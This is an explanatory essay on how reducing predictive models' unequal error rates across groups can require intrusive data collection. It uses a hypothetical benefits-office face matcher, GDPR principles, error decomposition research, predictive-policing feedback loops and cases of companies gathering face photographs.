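# When reducing a model's errors requires intrusive data collection about the people affected

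## Errors, personal data and intrusion

Governments, hospitals and companies use predictive models to decide whose claim to check, whose scan to send to a specialist and whose face resembles one on a list. These models often make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. One remedy is to collect more data about the people the model serves badly, which can reduce the mistakes but also reduces those people's privacy.

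Suppose a city's benefits office wants to stop people from claiming twice under different names. When someone applies, a face recognition model scores how similar the new photograph is to that of each person already receiving benefits. If a score is above a set value, the match threshold, the system reports the two photographs as the same person, and a clerk suspends the claim until the applicant proves otherwise. Each year, 9,000 honest people from the majority population and 1,000 from an ethnic minority apply. The system wrongly reports a match for 90 of the majority applicants (1%) and 20 of the minority applicants (2%). The manager finds this unacceptable and proposes to collect more data about the minority.

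The 110 wrongly suspended applicants are false positives, because the system reported a match where there was none. A false negative would be a person who really is claiming twice and whom the system lets through. If the office raises the match threshold, some of the 110 avoid suspension, but more double claimants get paid. Which mistake is worse depends on what each one does to people. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of software that filters job applications. A false positive wastes some time on interviewing an unqualified candidate, while a false negative denies a qualified candidate the chance of a job.

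The error gap is the difference between a model's error rates for two groups, in this case one percentage point for false positives. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) calculates the gap separately for false positives, false negatives and all errors together. A model can have no gap on one of these measures and a wide gap on another. For more than two groups, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) uses the largest difference in accuracy between any pair. An overall error rate can hide these gaps. The benefits office could truthfully report that it wrongly flags 1.1% of honest applicants, which is close to the majority's rate because the minority makes up only a tenth of the total.

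The office also holds photographs for two separate purposes. The training set contains the examples from which the model learned to tell faces apart. The reference database contains photographs of current claimants, which the system searches whenever somebody applies. A person whose picture is only in the training set will never come up as a match, but a person in the reference database can come up at any time while the picture stays there. Each picture added to the database is also one more face with which an honest applicant might be confused. The manager's phrase "more data about the minority" could refer to either the training set or the reference database.

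### Three demands for data

The phrase is vague in another way too, since it does not settle what kind of data the office needs.

Reducing a model's errors may require data on more people. Models tend to do poorly on kinds of people who were scarce in the training set. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for the EU's own institutions, gives the examples of face recognition and of a medical model that may perform worse in rural hospitals because it was built mostly on data from urban ones. In this case, the office would photograph several thousand minority residents and retrain the model. It would need very little data about each of them, perhaps a few pictures and no name.

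Reducing errors may instead require more facts about each person. Suppose that many of the false matches are between sisters or cousins, whose photographs the model can't reliably tell apart however much it is trained. Thousands of new faces would then help little, and the office would want other information, such as fingerprints or family records. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of people among whom the error gap is especially wide, and using those clusters to decide what else to record. Some researchers would gather the extra facts only for the group with the higher error rate, an approach known as active fairness. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, observe that its proponents consider it an advantage that the better-served group's results don't change.

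Measuring how a model's errors are distributed across groups also requires group labels, even if the labels don't improve any single prediction. The manager could compare 1% with 2% only because somebody had recorded which applicants belonged to the minority. Cresswell points out that measuring or correcting a model's fairness usually requires such labels, and that age, gender and race are the sort of information that should be private, since storing them exposes people to leaks and hacks. US credit law generally bars lenders from collecting demographic data in connection with a credit transaction, but Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that "protecting" traits in this way can shelter discrimination.

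The office's model may make errors because it learned from too few examples (variance), because the recorded facts do not determine the outcome (noise), or because a model of that type cannot fit the pattern (model bias). The cause determines whether data on more people or more facts about each person would help.

### What makes collection intrusive

Intrusion is the harm done to a person when somebody collects, keeps or reuses data about them, whether or not any further harm follows. A resident whose photograph stays in the office's files for ten years has been intruded on to some degree, even if nobody ever opens it. Cooper and Abrams go further and describe data collection as often a form of surveillance, which in the United States has fallen more heavily on some groups, including Japanese Americans during the Second World War, Muslims after 2001, and Black activists from Martin Luther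 King to Black Lives Matter. For these groups, even a request for "a bit more data" comes with that history. The severity of an intrusion depends on several factors that vary independently.

How intrusive data collection is depends a lot on whether people can refuse it. An applicant who needs the money for rent cannot realistically decline to be photographed. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to use less data in machine learning, links choice to where the data is trimmed. When a patient's own device removes or blurs some details before sending the rest to a hospital, the patient decides what to withhold. The patient has to trust the hospital if it trims the data only after receiving everything.

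The sensitivity of the data also matters. European data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health, genetic data, sex life and criminal convictions as information whose misuse can be especially harmful. But disclosing the same fact can harm one person much more than another. Cooper and Abrams criticise a proposal in the active fairness literature that assigns a burden to each fact and assumes it is the same for everyone. They argue that recording gender is a greater burden on transgender people, who face discrimination when they disclose it, than on others. The benefits office would have the same problem with its group labels. Ticking the minority's box on a form may feel riskier than ticking the majority's, especially to someone who remembers an earlier government.

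Some data are also permanent. People can change a password or move house, but they keep their fingerprints for life and, more or less, their faces. Data can persist inside the model too. European law lets people ask an organisation to erase the data it holds about them, but the EDPS warns that erasure is especially hard once training has absorbed the records into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

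Staab and colleagues count six points at which an outsider or an untrustworthy insider could gain access to personal data, from the raw records at collection, through the stored copies, to the finished model. The model is a risk because an attacker can sometimes work out from its behaviour whether a given person was in the training set, a technique called membership inference. One clue is that models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. If the training set consisted of patients at an HIV clinic, knowing that someone was in it reveals their diagnosis.

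This kind of exposure can be greatest for the people a correction is meant to help, at least when engineers constrain the model and leave the data unchanged. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found in its experiments that forcing a model to treat groups more equally raised the privacy risk to the disadvantaged group's training records. The risk rose more where that group was small or the original gap was wide, probably because the model memorises the few examples it has of such people.

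A final risk is that data collected for one purpose will be reused for another. The EDPS has cautioned that people may lose control of their information when developers copy personal data from websites to train models, because the copying happens without their knowledge, against their expectations and for a new purpose. The law still applies to data that were already public. In the benefits office, a single administrative decision could move the 5,000 photographs that residents gave for training into the reference database or to the police, without any scraping.

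Technical safeguards address only part of this problem. Differential privacy, the best-known of them, is a mathematical guarantee that a model would be nearly the same with or without any one person's record, which limits what an attacker can learn about that person from the model. Datta and colleagues object that it does not restrict the collection or use of personal data. They cite a Pew survey in which 64% of American adults were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable with their personal data being shared with outside research groups, even to improve society.

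### Two principles in the GDPR

Two adjacent principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in its own version, bear on the manager's proposal. Article 5(1)(c), the data minimisation principle, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and obliges whoever is responsible for the data to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccuracies without delay.

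Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes a stricter view of minimisation. According to its *Principles of Data Protection*, an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means, and should store them for a strict minimum of time. A machine-learning developer can comply by using fewer people's records, which Staab and colleagues call horizontal minimisation, or by using less information about each person, such as an age range instead of an exact age, which they call vertical minimisation. Using fewer records leaves each remaining person as exposed as before. Photographing more residents, as the manager might request, would go against horizontal minimisation, while collecting fingerprints or group labels would go against vertical minimisation.

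Minimisation also requires enough data for the purpose, because the data must be "adequate". The EDPS accordingly describes a balance between giving an AI system enough personal data to function accurately and limiting the data to what the purpose requires. How much data an organisation may use therefore depends largely on how it words its purpose. The photographs the benefits office already has may be enough to detect double claims, but if it wants to detect them with equal error rates for every group, the same principle may well allow more data.

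The accuracy principle concerns the data held about a person. The office must correct a misspelled name, or a photograph filed under the wrong applicant, but Article 5(1)(d) does not by itself set an error rate that the face recognition model has to meet. Both the EDPS and the ICO therefore use a separate term, statistical accuracy, for how often a system gets the answer right. In the ICO's view, an AI system does not have to be right every time to comply, because many of its outputs are informed guesses and an organisation can record them as such. If the system flags an honest applicant, a file entry of "score above threshold, identity unconfirmed" is still accurate, but an entry of "claimed twice" is not.

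The separation is not complete. A model's guess about a person is itself personal data, and the EDPS notes that an organisation that never tests its model may produce inaccurate personal data, which would conflict with the accuracy principle. The ICO instead relies on fairness, which it says requires a system to be sufficiently accurate for its purpose. What counts as sufficient depends on the case, and the ICO's guidance has been under review since Britain changed its data protection law in June 2025.

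The EU is also revising its rules. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a common position on simplifying data protection law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The final text still has to be negotiated, so the changes are not yet law.

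### Who gives the data and who avoids the error

Suppose the manager's plan works perfectly. The office photographs 5,000 minority residents and retrains the model, and the minority's false positive rate falls from 2% to 1%. Each year, ten honest applicants keep a benefit they would otherwise have lost for a while. Nobody can say in advance who they will be. Most of the 5,000 will never have a claim wrongly suspended, with or without the new model, and some of the ten may have moved to the city after the office took the photographs. But the office takes the photographs only once and ten people benefit every year, so after a decade a hundred people will have avoided a wrongful suspension.

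The majority contributes nothing under this plan. Cooper and Abrams consider this unfair in itself, because the disadvantaged group has to carry the burden of producing fair results, while the group that was already better off is also watched less.

Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, tries to quantify the imbalance by dividing a group's benefit from a model by its privacy exposure. Benefit is the share of the group's members who receive a positive prediction. Exposure is the difference between the model's accuracy on group members in its training set and its accuracy on new ones, because a large difference suggests that the model has memorised individuals. Suppose a model is 85% accurate for new people in two groups, but 95% accurate on the training examples from one group and 88% accurate on those from the other. An ordinary comparison of error rates would show no difference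 between the groups, but the first group's exposure is more than three times as large.

When Naidu applied the measure to COMPAS, a dataset on predicting reoffending in the United States, Black defendants had both greater exposure and a higher rate of harmful predictions. A standard comparison of outcomes had barely changed across privacy settings. The measure rests on the principle that a group that involuntarily bears more exposure is owed proportionally more benefit, which Naidu presents as one ethical position among several. The measure counts only what might leak from a trained model, so five thousand photographs in the benefits office's files would not affect it until someone trained a model on them.

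The people who gain may also live in another city. If the company that supplies the model sells the improved version elsewhere, it will spare applicants there from errors even though they gave up nothing for it, and the 5,000 will probably never hear of them.

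## Which errors more data can remove

The manager of the benefits office expected 5,000 more photographs to halve the minority's false positive rate. That could happen only if the errors came mainly from variance, because adding people to the training set does not reduce noise or model bias. Chen and colleagues define variance, noise and bias precisely and show how each contributes to the error gap.

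### Noise, model bias and variance

In theory, the office could compare three answers about the same pair of photographs. The best possible answer would come from somebody who knew exactly how often pairs that look like this one show the same person. The typical answer is the majority vote the office would get if it trained its model many times, each time on a different sample of the same size. The actual answer comes from the one model the office trained.

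Noise is the error that even the best possible answer contains, such as the office's false matches between sisters. Model bias is the distance between the typical answer and the best possible one. For example, a model that can only draw straight lines will have some bias if it has to follow a curved border. Variance is the distance between the actual answer and the typical one. It depends on who happened to be in the training set, and it tends to be large for groups with few members there.

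A group's error is the sum of the three:

error = noise + model bias + variance

The error gap is the difference between two groups' sums, so differences in one term can cancel differences in another. One group may have little noise and a lot of variance while another has the reverse, and their error rates may be equal. More data on both groups would then create a gap. For yes-or-no predictions, Chen and colleagues attach weights to the noise and variance terms, because a model whose typical answer is wrong will sometimes be right by luck.

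If the groups differ in variance, the organisation needs data on more people from the group with the higher variance. If they differ in model bias, it needs a more flexible model but no new data. If they differ in noise, it has to record something new about each person. Chen and colleagues give a partial test for telling these apart, which an organisation can run on data it already holds. Noise depends on the recorded facts and not on the model, so if an engineer trains two types of model on the same records and the gap between the groups' errors changes, the change must come from model bias or variance. Retraining on resampled records then gives an estimate of the variance.

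Noise is the hardest part of the error to deal with, and Chen and colleagues explain why in their Proposition 1. If noise differs between two groups, a model can have an expected error gap of zero only if it gets additional information or has more model bias or variance than the best possible model. For the gap to be zero, differences in model bias and variance must exactly offset the difference in noise, but the best possible model has neither model bias nor variance.

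Making a model less accurate for the better-served group can always offset the difference, and some published methods do this by randomising a share of the decisions about that group. The benefits office could equalise its false positive rates by suspending another 90 honest majority applicants, chosen at random, but this would not help any minority applicant. Chen and colleagues consider such methods ethically unjustifiable for clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. An organisation facing unequal noise can ask people for new facts, deliberately treat the better-served group worse, or accept the gap.

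### How error falls as the training set grows

Engineers can estimate how much more people would help by plotting a group's error against the number of its members in the training set. For many kinds of model, including deep neural networks, this learning curve roughly follows

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of people. α sets how much error there is to remove and β how fast it disappears. δ is the floor, which consists of the noise and whatever model bias would remain with unlimited data.

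Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 for both groups in a city. The majority has 100,000 people in the training set and a floor of 0.05, so its error is 0.053. The minority has 1,000 people and a floor of 0.10, so its error is 0.132. If the majority's data stay the same, adding minority data lowers the minority's error as follows.

| Minority members in the training set | Minority error | Error gap |
|---|---|---|
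| 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.057 |
| 100,000 | 0.103 | 0.050 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.047 |

The first 9,000 additional people cut the minority's error by 2.2 percentage points, and the next 90,000 cut it by only 0.7. Each person in the first group therefore reduces the error about thirty times as much as each person in the second, though all give up the same data. Even unlimited minority data would leave an error of 0.100, nearly twice the majority's, and only new variables or a better model could reduce it further.

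The city could draw such a curve before approaching anybody, by training on 250, 500 and then all 1,000 of the minority records it has and seeing how quickly the error falls. The fitted curve would be a reasonable guide to how much data from the next few thousand people would reduce the error, but a poor guide to the floor, because at small sample sizes the removable error is much larger than the floor. Chen and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true floor, and extrapolating from small samples still gave poor estimates of it. They also prove that two groups' curves can cross twice, so a gap between the groups can close and open again as data accumulate.

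### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied this analysis to three real datasets, and each called for a different remedy.

The first dataset contains about 32,600 people from a 1994 US census file, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between women and men in false negatives (high earners the model missed) fell by 40%. With the full data, the model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, though the margins of error overlap. It wrongly labelled 11% of lower-earning men and 3% of lower-earning women as high earners. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would reduce the gap in false negatives to about 4 percentage points but leave the gap in false positives at about 8, roughly where it already was.

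Part of the remaining gap was concentrated among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the recorded facts explain managers' pay better for men than for women. They propose dividing "manager" into finer job categories, which would require collecting a new but only mildly intrusive fact about each person.

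The second dataset consists of clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, which a model used to predict who would die there. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the total and white patients made up 71%, so a group can be scarce in the data and still have a relatively low error. For some illnesses, error varied widely between groups. Among cancer patients, it ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for patients the hospital recorded as "Other", and among cardiac patients it ranged from 0.05 to 0.20.

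Chen and colleagues estimated that data on more cancer patients would not reduce the error, and recommended adding laboratory results and a fuller medical history. Nobody added those records and measured the effect. They are also much more personal than a more specific job title, and the patients are seriously ill.

The third dataset came closest to the result the benefits manager hoped for. A model predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text, and its squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The estimated floors for the two groups were almost identical, which suggested that the gap came from having too few reviews of women's books. Adding more of these while holding the number for men fixed brought the error for women's books below the error for men's. But the data were public reviews of books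 by a hundred popular authors, so collecting them intruded on hardly anyone's privacy.

### When the extra people come from somewhere else

The learning curve assumes that the new people are drawn from the same population as the old ones. In practice, a hospital that has used up its own records has to use another hospital's. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using data from twelve American hospitals. (Chen is Irene Chen, lead author of the 2018 paper.) They trained a model on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 patients from another.

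The outcome depended heavily on which hospital's data Tan and colleagues added. For Black patients, the best choice raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Chance probably accounts for some of these differences, because each model was tested on 400 patients, and only about 20 of them would be Black at a hospital where 5% of patients are Black.

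Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy for a group was not reliably linked to how many of the group's members the new data added or how much it raised their share of the training set. Picking the hospital whose patients looked most similar did not work either. A better guide was whether the new data brought the model's average prediction for a group closer to the group's actual rate. If 10% of a group's patients die and the model predicts death for 25%, its accuracy for that group cannot exceed 85%. To compare predictions with actual rates, a hospital needs outcomes and group labels for its own patients.

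They also tried calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs. They conclude that a well-chosen source combined with calibration usually works best. Their averages support this for White and "Other" patients, but for Black patients the best source did better without calibration. When the source was badly chosen, calibration increased the loss for "Other" patients from 3.4 points to 13.

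In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) challenge the manager's plan more directly. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training set, then tested the model on a population that still included the group. They did this on seven datasets, covering income, reoffending, crime, employment, credit, chest X-rays and skin conditions. In most cases the error gap barely changed. On the census income data, the gap in false negatives between men and women was 0.08 with all the women present and 0.09 with four-fifths of them removed. It reached 0.21 only when no women remained. On the X-rays, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.06.

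This seems inconsistent with the 40% fall that Chen and colleagues found on the same census data, but they enlarged the whole training set, whereas Ceccon and colleagues changed only the number of women. The results probably differ because a model learns much about women's incomes from men's records, since education and occupation predict pay for both. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, found the same kind of transfer in a mathematical model of two groups that is simple enough to solve exactly. A group's share of the data is one of six sources of unequal accuracy in that model. The others include how varied the group's members are, how large the dataset is overall, and whether the same facts predict the same outcome in both groups. When they do, the majority's records can substitute for many of the minority's.

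Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their result to justify neglecting inclusion. None of their datasets involves recognising faces, so their result does not settle the benefits office's case. They recommend that an organisation with only a few good records from a disadvantaged group should generally prioritise using them to test the model rather than to train it.

An organisation that still wants more training data can choose whose data to add. In *Fairness Without Harm*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) score each candidate record by estimating whether training on it would reduce both the model's error and its unfairness on a small validation set. Only that set needs group labels, and in one experiment about 400 labelled photographs were enough. On photographs of celebrities, the method narrowed the differences between men and women in the model's results more than rival ways of choosing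 data did at similar accuracy. The method reduces the need for group labels but not for data collection, because the organisation must already hold data on everyone in the pool it chooses from.

### Asking more about people who are hard to classify

When noise is the problem, the organisation needs more facts, but perhaps not about everybody. A doctor orders tests for a patient only until the diagnosis is clear. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) applies the same approach in a procedure for reducing error gaps.

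Suppose a poverty programme has to decide which households are poor enough to qualify. It sets a lower threshold of 10% and an upper one of 90%, and then proceeds as follows for each household:

1. An official asks for one fact, such as the number of rooms, and the model estimates the probability that the household is poor.
2. If the estimate is below 10% or above 90%, the questions stop and the programme decides.
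3. If it lies in between, the official asks for the next fact and the model revises its estimate.
4. The questions also stop when there are none left, or when further answers have ceased to make the estimate noticeably more certain.

One household might reach 94% after two questions, while another might be at 55% after two and 40% after six, and reach 8% only after fifteen. The official can ask the questions in a fixed order, from most to least informative on average, or choose each one based on the household's earlier answers. The model has to work with incomplete answers, so Noriega-Campero and colleagues use a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. When a tree splits on a missing answer, the program follows both branches and averages the results.

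In a simpler version, the programme sets how many questions each group answers, for instance ten for urban households and twenty for rural ones. Either version can equalise errors without deciding anyone's case at random. Part of the equality comes from asking fewer questions of the group that is easier to classify, which reduces the burden on its members but raises their error rate.

Noriega-Campero and colleagues tested the approach on 70,305 Mexican households, about 49,000 people in the census income data, 1,000 German credit applicants and 906 people whom a model screened for heart disease. They aimed for equal odds, meaning that two groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, and achieved it on the Mexican, German and heart disease data. For the same average number of questions, their method generally produced fewer errors of both kinds than randomising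 decisions did. Setting the number of questions for each person tended to work better than setting it for each group.

On the income data, no number of questions tested gave white and non-white people the same pair of error rates, so active fairness could not achieve equal odds between them. This is the kind of obstacle that Proposition 1 describes. Active fairness can choose how many of the facts in a dataset to use for each person, but if those facts are less informative about one group, someone has to collect other kinds of facts.

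The method has two weaknesses as a way to limit intrusion. First, it gives every fact the same weight, so asking about the heating system counts as much as asking about a diagnosis. Noriega-Campero and colleagues say that it could weight facts differently, including by how much they intrude on privacy, but they did not test this, and Cooper and Abrams's objection about who carries the burden still applies. Second, the method can spare future applicants some questions only because the model first learned from people who answered all of them.

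Two later papers change the rule for when to ask. In *DADI*, Bakker, Riverón Valdés and colleagues (2019) train a program to choose the next question and decide when to stop, and penalise it if the collected answers reveal the person's protected group. A postcode can reveal somebody's race in a segregated city such as Chicago, so the program can skip it there and request it in a well-mixed city, where it may not. But they aim to equalise rates of favourable decisions, not error rates.

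Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, seek extra facts only where the answer could change the decision. In their example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400, and checking an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have good credit records, and a loan to any of them is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no records. Half of them would make good use of a loan, worth $1,000, and half would get no value from it, but the lender cannot tell which is which. Without checks, the lender funds the five applicants with good records, for a total of $3,750. If it checks all eight of the others, it can expect to find four good borrowers and fund them instead, for $4,000. The lender asks nothing more of the five with good records, while all eight of the others have to show how they pay their bills and four of them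 still get no loan.

### Wrong labels

Everything so far assumes that the training records are correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that they are not. But a model that predicts disease learns from doctors' diagnoses. If doctors have often missed a disease in women, the training set contains sick women labelled as healthy, and adding more such records would reinforce the error in the model.

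Ceccon and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by corrupting some on purpose. In the disadvantaged group, they changed a fraction of the positive labels, such as a high income or a visible disease, to negative. Changing 20% of them raised the gap in false negatives between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21 on the income data and from 0.01 to 0.09 on the chest X-rays. On the income data, mislabelling one in five high-earning women did about as much damage as leaving every woman out of the training set.

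They then checked whether including the group still helped when a fifth of its positive labels were wrong. In six of eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when they left the group out. Most of these differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they don't show that exclusion is better. Still, the experiment shows that adding people with unreliable labels often brings no benefit that could justify the intrusion.

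The damage was greatest where other recorded facts revealed which group a person belonged to. On the income data, a model could predict gender almost perfectly from the remaining columns, so it could learn a separate, mistaken rule for women. Removing the most revealing columns weakened the effect. This complicates the remedy for noise, because each new fact about a person may also indicate their group, and a model trained on wrong labels can use that fact to their disadvantage.

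Wrong labels are also easy to overlook. An organisation usually tests a model on records from the same source as its training set, so the test labels contain the same mistakes. If the hospital's model predicts that a sick woman is healthy, and her file wrongly records her as healthy, the prediction counts as correct. A learning curve based on those files could fall steadily while the model missed as many sick women as before. Finding the mistake requires better evidence about some of the patients, such as a second diagnosis by a different method.

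### Records that depend on earlier decisions

Records can also mislead when all of them are true. Police departments use predictive policing software to decide where to patrol, and the crimes officers find on patrol become data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this cycle with an urn of coloured balls.

A town has two areas and one police officer. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, he or she adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

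If a patrol has the same chance of finding a crime in either area, the officer should end up dividing the days equally, but in general this does not happen. The long-run split is random, and the odds depend only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. If the officer spends 90% of days in area A, about 90% of new records will come from there, which seems to confirm that the patrols are in the right place, and further days of patrolling will not correct the split.

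If the areas differ slightly, the result is more extreme. With a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and 11% in area B, all patrols eventually go to B, although B has only 52% of the crime. Each patrol in B is slightly more likely to add a ball, which leads to more patrols in B, and no records from A arrive to correct the imbalance.

Residents' reports help because they do not depend on where the officer goes. If reports and patrol records carry equal weight in this example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area A 46.4% of patrols in the long run, close to its 47.6% share of the crime. The error grows with the difference between the areas and with the weight given to patrol records, and it disappears only when the areas are identical or the department ignores what its patrols find.

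Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with figures from Oakland, California, using past police records as the starting balls and public health estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, one should have received 57% of the patrols, but with patrol records alone it ended up with all of them. They then simulated PredPol, a commercial program the Los Angeles police used at the time. Its predictions swung widely from one run to the next and did not settle on the right split.

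Their remedy is to discard some records. If officers spend 90% of their time in area A, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. The remaining records reflect how common crime is rather than how often the police looked. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct split, so the department got a better estimate from fewer records. The method assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say their solution might fail in that case.

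The same problem arises wherever an organisation's decisions determine what it can observe. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer learns whether people perform well only if it hires them. The benefits office would face the same problem if its clerks investigated only the claims the model flagged. If both groups cheated equally often but the model caught a larger share of the minority's double claimants, the files would make the minority look more dishonest, and a model retrained on those files would flag minority applicants more. The office could avoid this by also investigating a random sample of claims, but it would then be investigating people it had no reason to suspect.

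## More faces, match thresholds and photo databases in police facial recognition

Police forces run much the same system as the benefits office, on a larger scale and with worse consequences for anyone it wrongly picks out. A supplier can reduce those errors by training the model on more faces, and a force can reduce them by raising the match threshold or changing whose photographs it searches. After 2018, several technology companies sought photographs of darker-skinned people, often without telling them what the pictures were for. British police raised their threshold in 2024 and lowered it again a month later.

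### How a face search works

Suppose a shop's camera records a thief. An officer uploads a still from the footage, called the probe image. The software finds the face, locates the eyes and adjusts the picture to a standard size and position. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The network is trained to produce similar numbers for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar numbers for pictures of different people.

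Next, the software compares this template with that of every photograph in the reference database and gives each pair a similarity score. Two settings, the maximum number of candidates and the match threshold, determine what the officer sees, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of British police software by the country's measurement institute. Without a threshold, the search always returns somebody, even if the police have never photographed the thief. An operator discards candidates who are clearly someone else and passes any likely match to the investigating officer.

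A false positive in such a search affects a person in the reference database, who may become a suspect in a crime they know nothing about.

Error gaps arise when the templates of one group are more similar to one another than those of other groups. A network trained on photos of few West African women may produce similar templates for two strangers from that group. If the police apply the same threshold to everybody, more pairs of strangers from that group will score above it.

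### The evidence that led companies to collect more faces

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru brought the problem to wide attention in *Gender Shades* (2018). They gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified them as male or female. The highest error rate for any product was 0.8% on lighter-skinned men and 34.7% on darker-skinned women. The study tested gender classification rather than recognition of individuals, so its results did not apply directly to police searches.

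Microsoft announced within months that it had expanded its training data and improved its model. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. This quick improvement suggests that much of the original error was variance or model bias rather than noise, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from additional faces.

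In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs that US agencies already held, including police mugshots and visa pictures. When comparing photographs in pairs, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. False negatives varied much less. Several algorithms from China did not have a higher false match rate for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data is a cause, but NIST could not confirm this because it had no access to the training sets. Some of the algorithms that search a database for a match had no detectable gap in false positives.

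NIST still publishes results by sex, age and region of birth, and wide gaps remain. CaraComp sells face comparison software, and its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the top-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio compares groups at opposite extremes and does not show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800, which might be tolerable for unlocking a phone but not for searching millions of photographs.

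### How companies obtained the faces

In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs intended to help researchers make their training sets more varied. IBM took the pictures from a much larger public collection of images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It added measurements of each face, such as the distances between features, and estimates of skin colour, age and gender.

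The photographers had chosen Creative Commons licences, which let strangers reuse a picture. The people in the photographs had not agreed to anything, and IBM told neither group about the dataset. Olivia Solon reported for NBC News that March that a public relations executive in Boston had taken more than 700 of the photographs, and that none of the people in them knew about this use. IBM offered to remove pictures on request but did not publish a list of the ones it had used. Photographers therefore had to guess which pictures to ask about, and people who appeared in someone else's picture had almost no chance of finding out.

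Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM in 2020. Illinois law requires companies to inform people in writing and get their written consent before capturing the geometry of their faces. A federal judge in Chicago let most of the case go ahead. Vance and Janecyk also sued companies that had downloaded the collection, but in October 2022 a judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. IBM had already announced in June 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, citing its opposition to mass surveillance and racial profiling. Its own products therefore had less than 18 months to benefit from the million faces, though other researchers may have gained something from them.

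Google's contractors offered passers-by a $5 gift card for a face scan, to collect data for the face-unlocking feature of its Pixel 4 phone. In October 2019, the New York *Daily News* reported that managers had told the contractors to seek out people with darker skin, and had sent a team to Atlanta to look for homeless people in particular. Several contractors said they had instructions to describe the task as a "selfie game", conceal that the phone was recording, and hurry people through the questions. Google said it needed a diverse sample so that the feature would work for everyone. It suspended the research after the report and began an investigation. The phone went on sale later that month.

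A homeless person who needs five dollars cannot easily refuse, much like the benefits applicant who needs to pay the rent. Google could have explained its reasonable purpose in one sentence, so it did not need to deceive people to reduce the error gap. The deception may only have made the collection faster.

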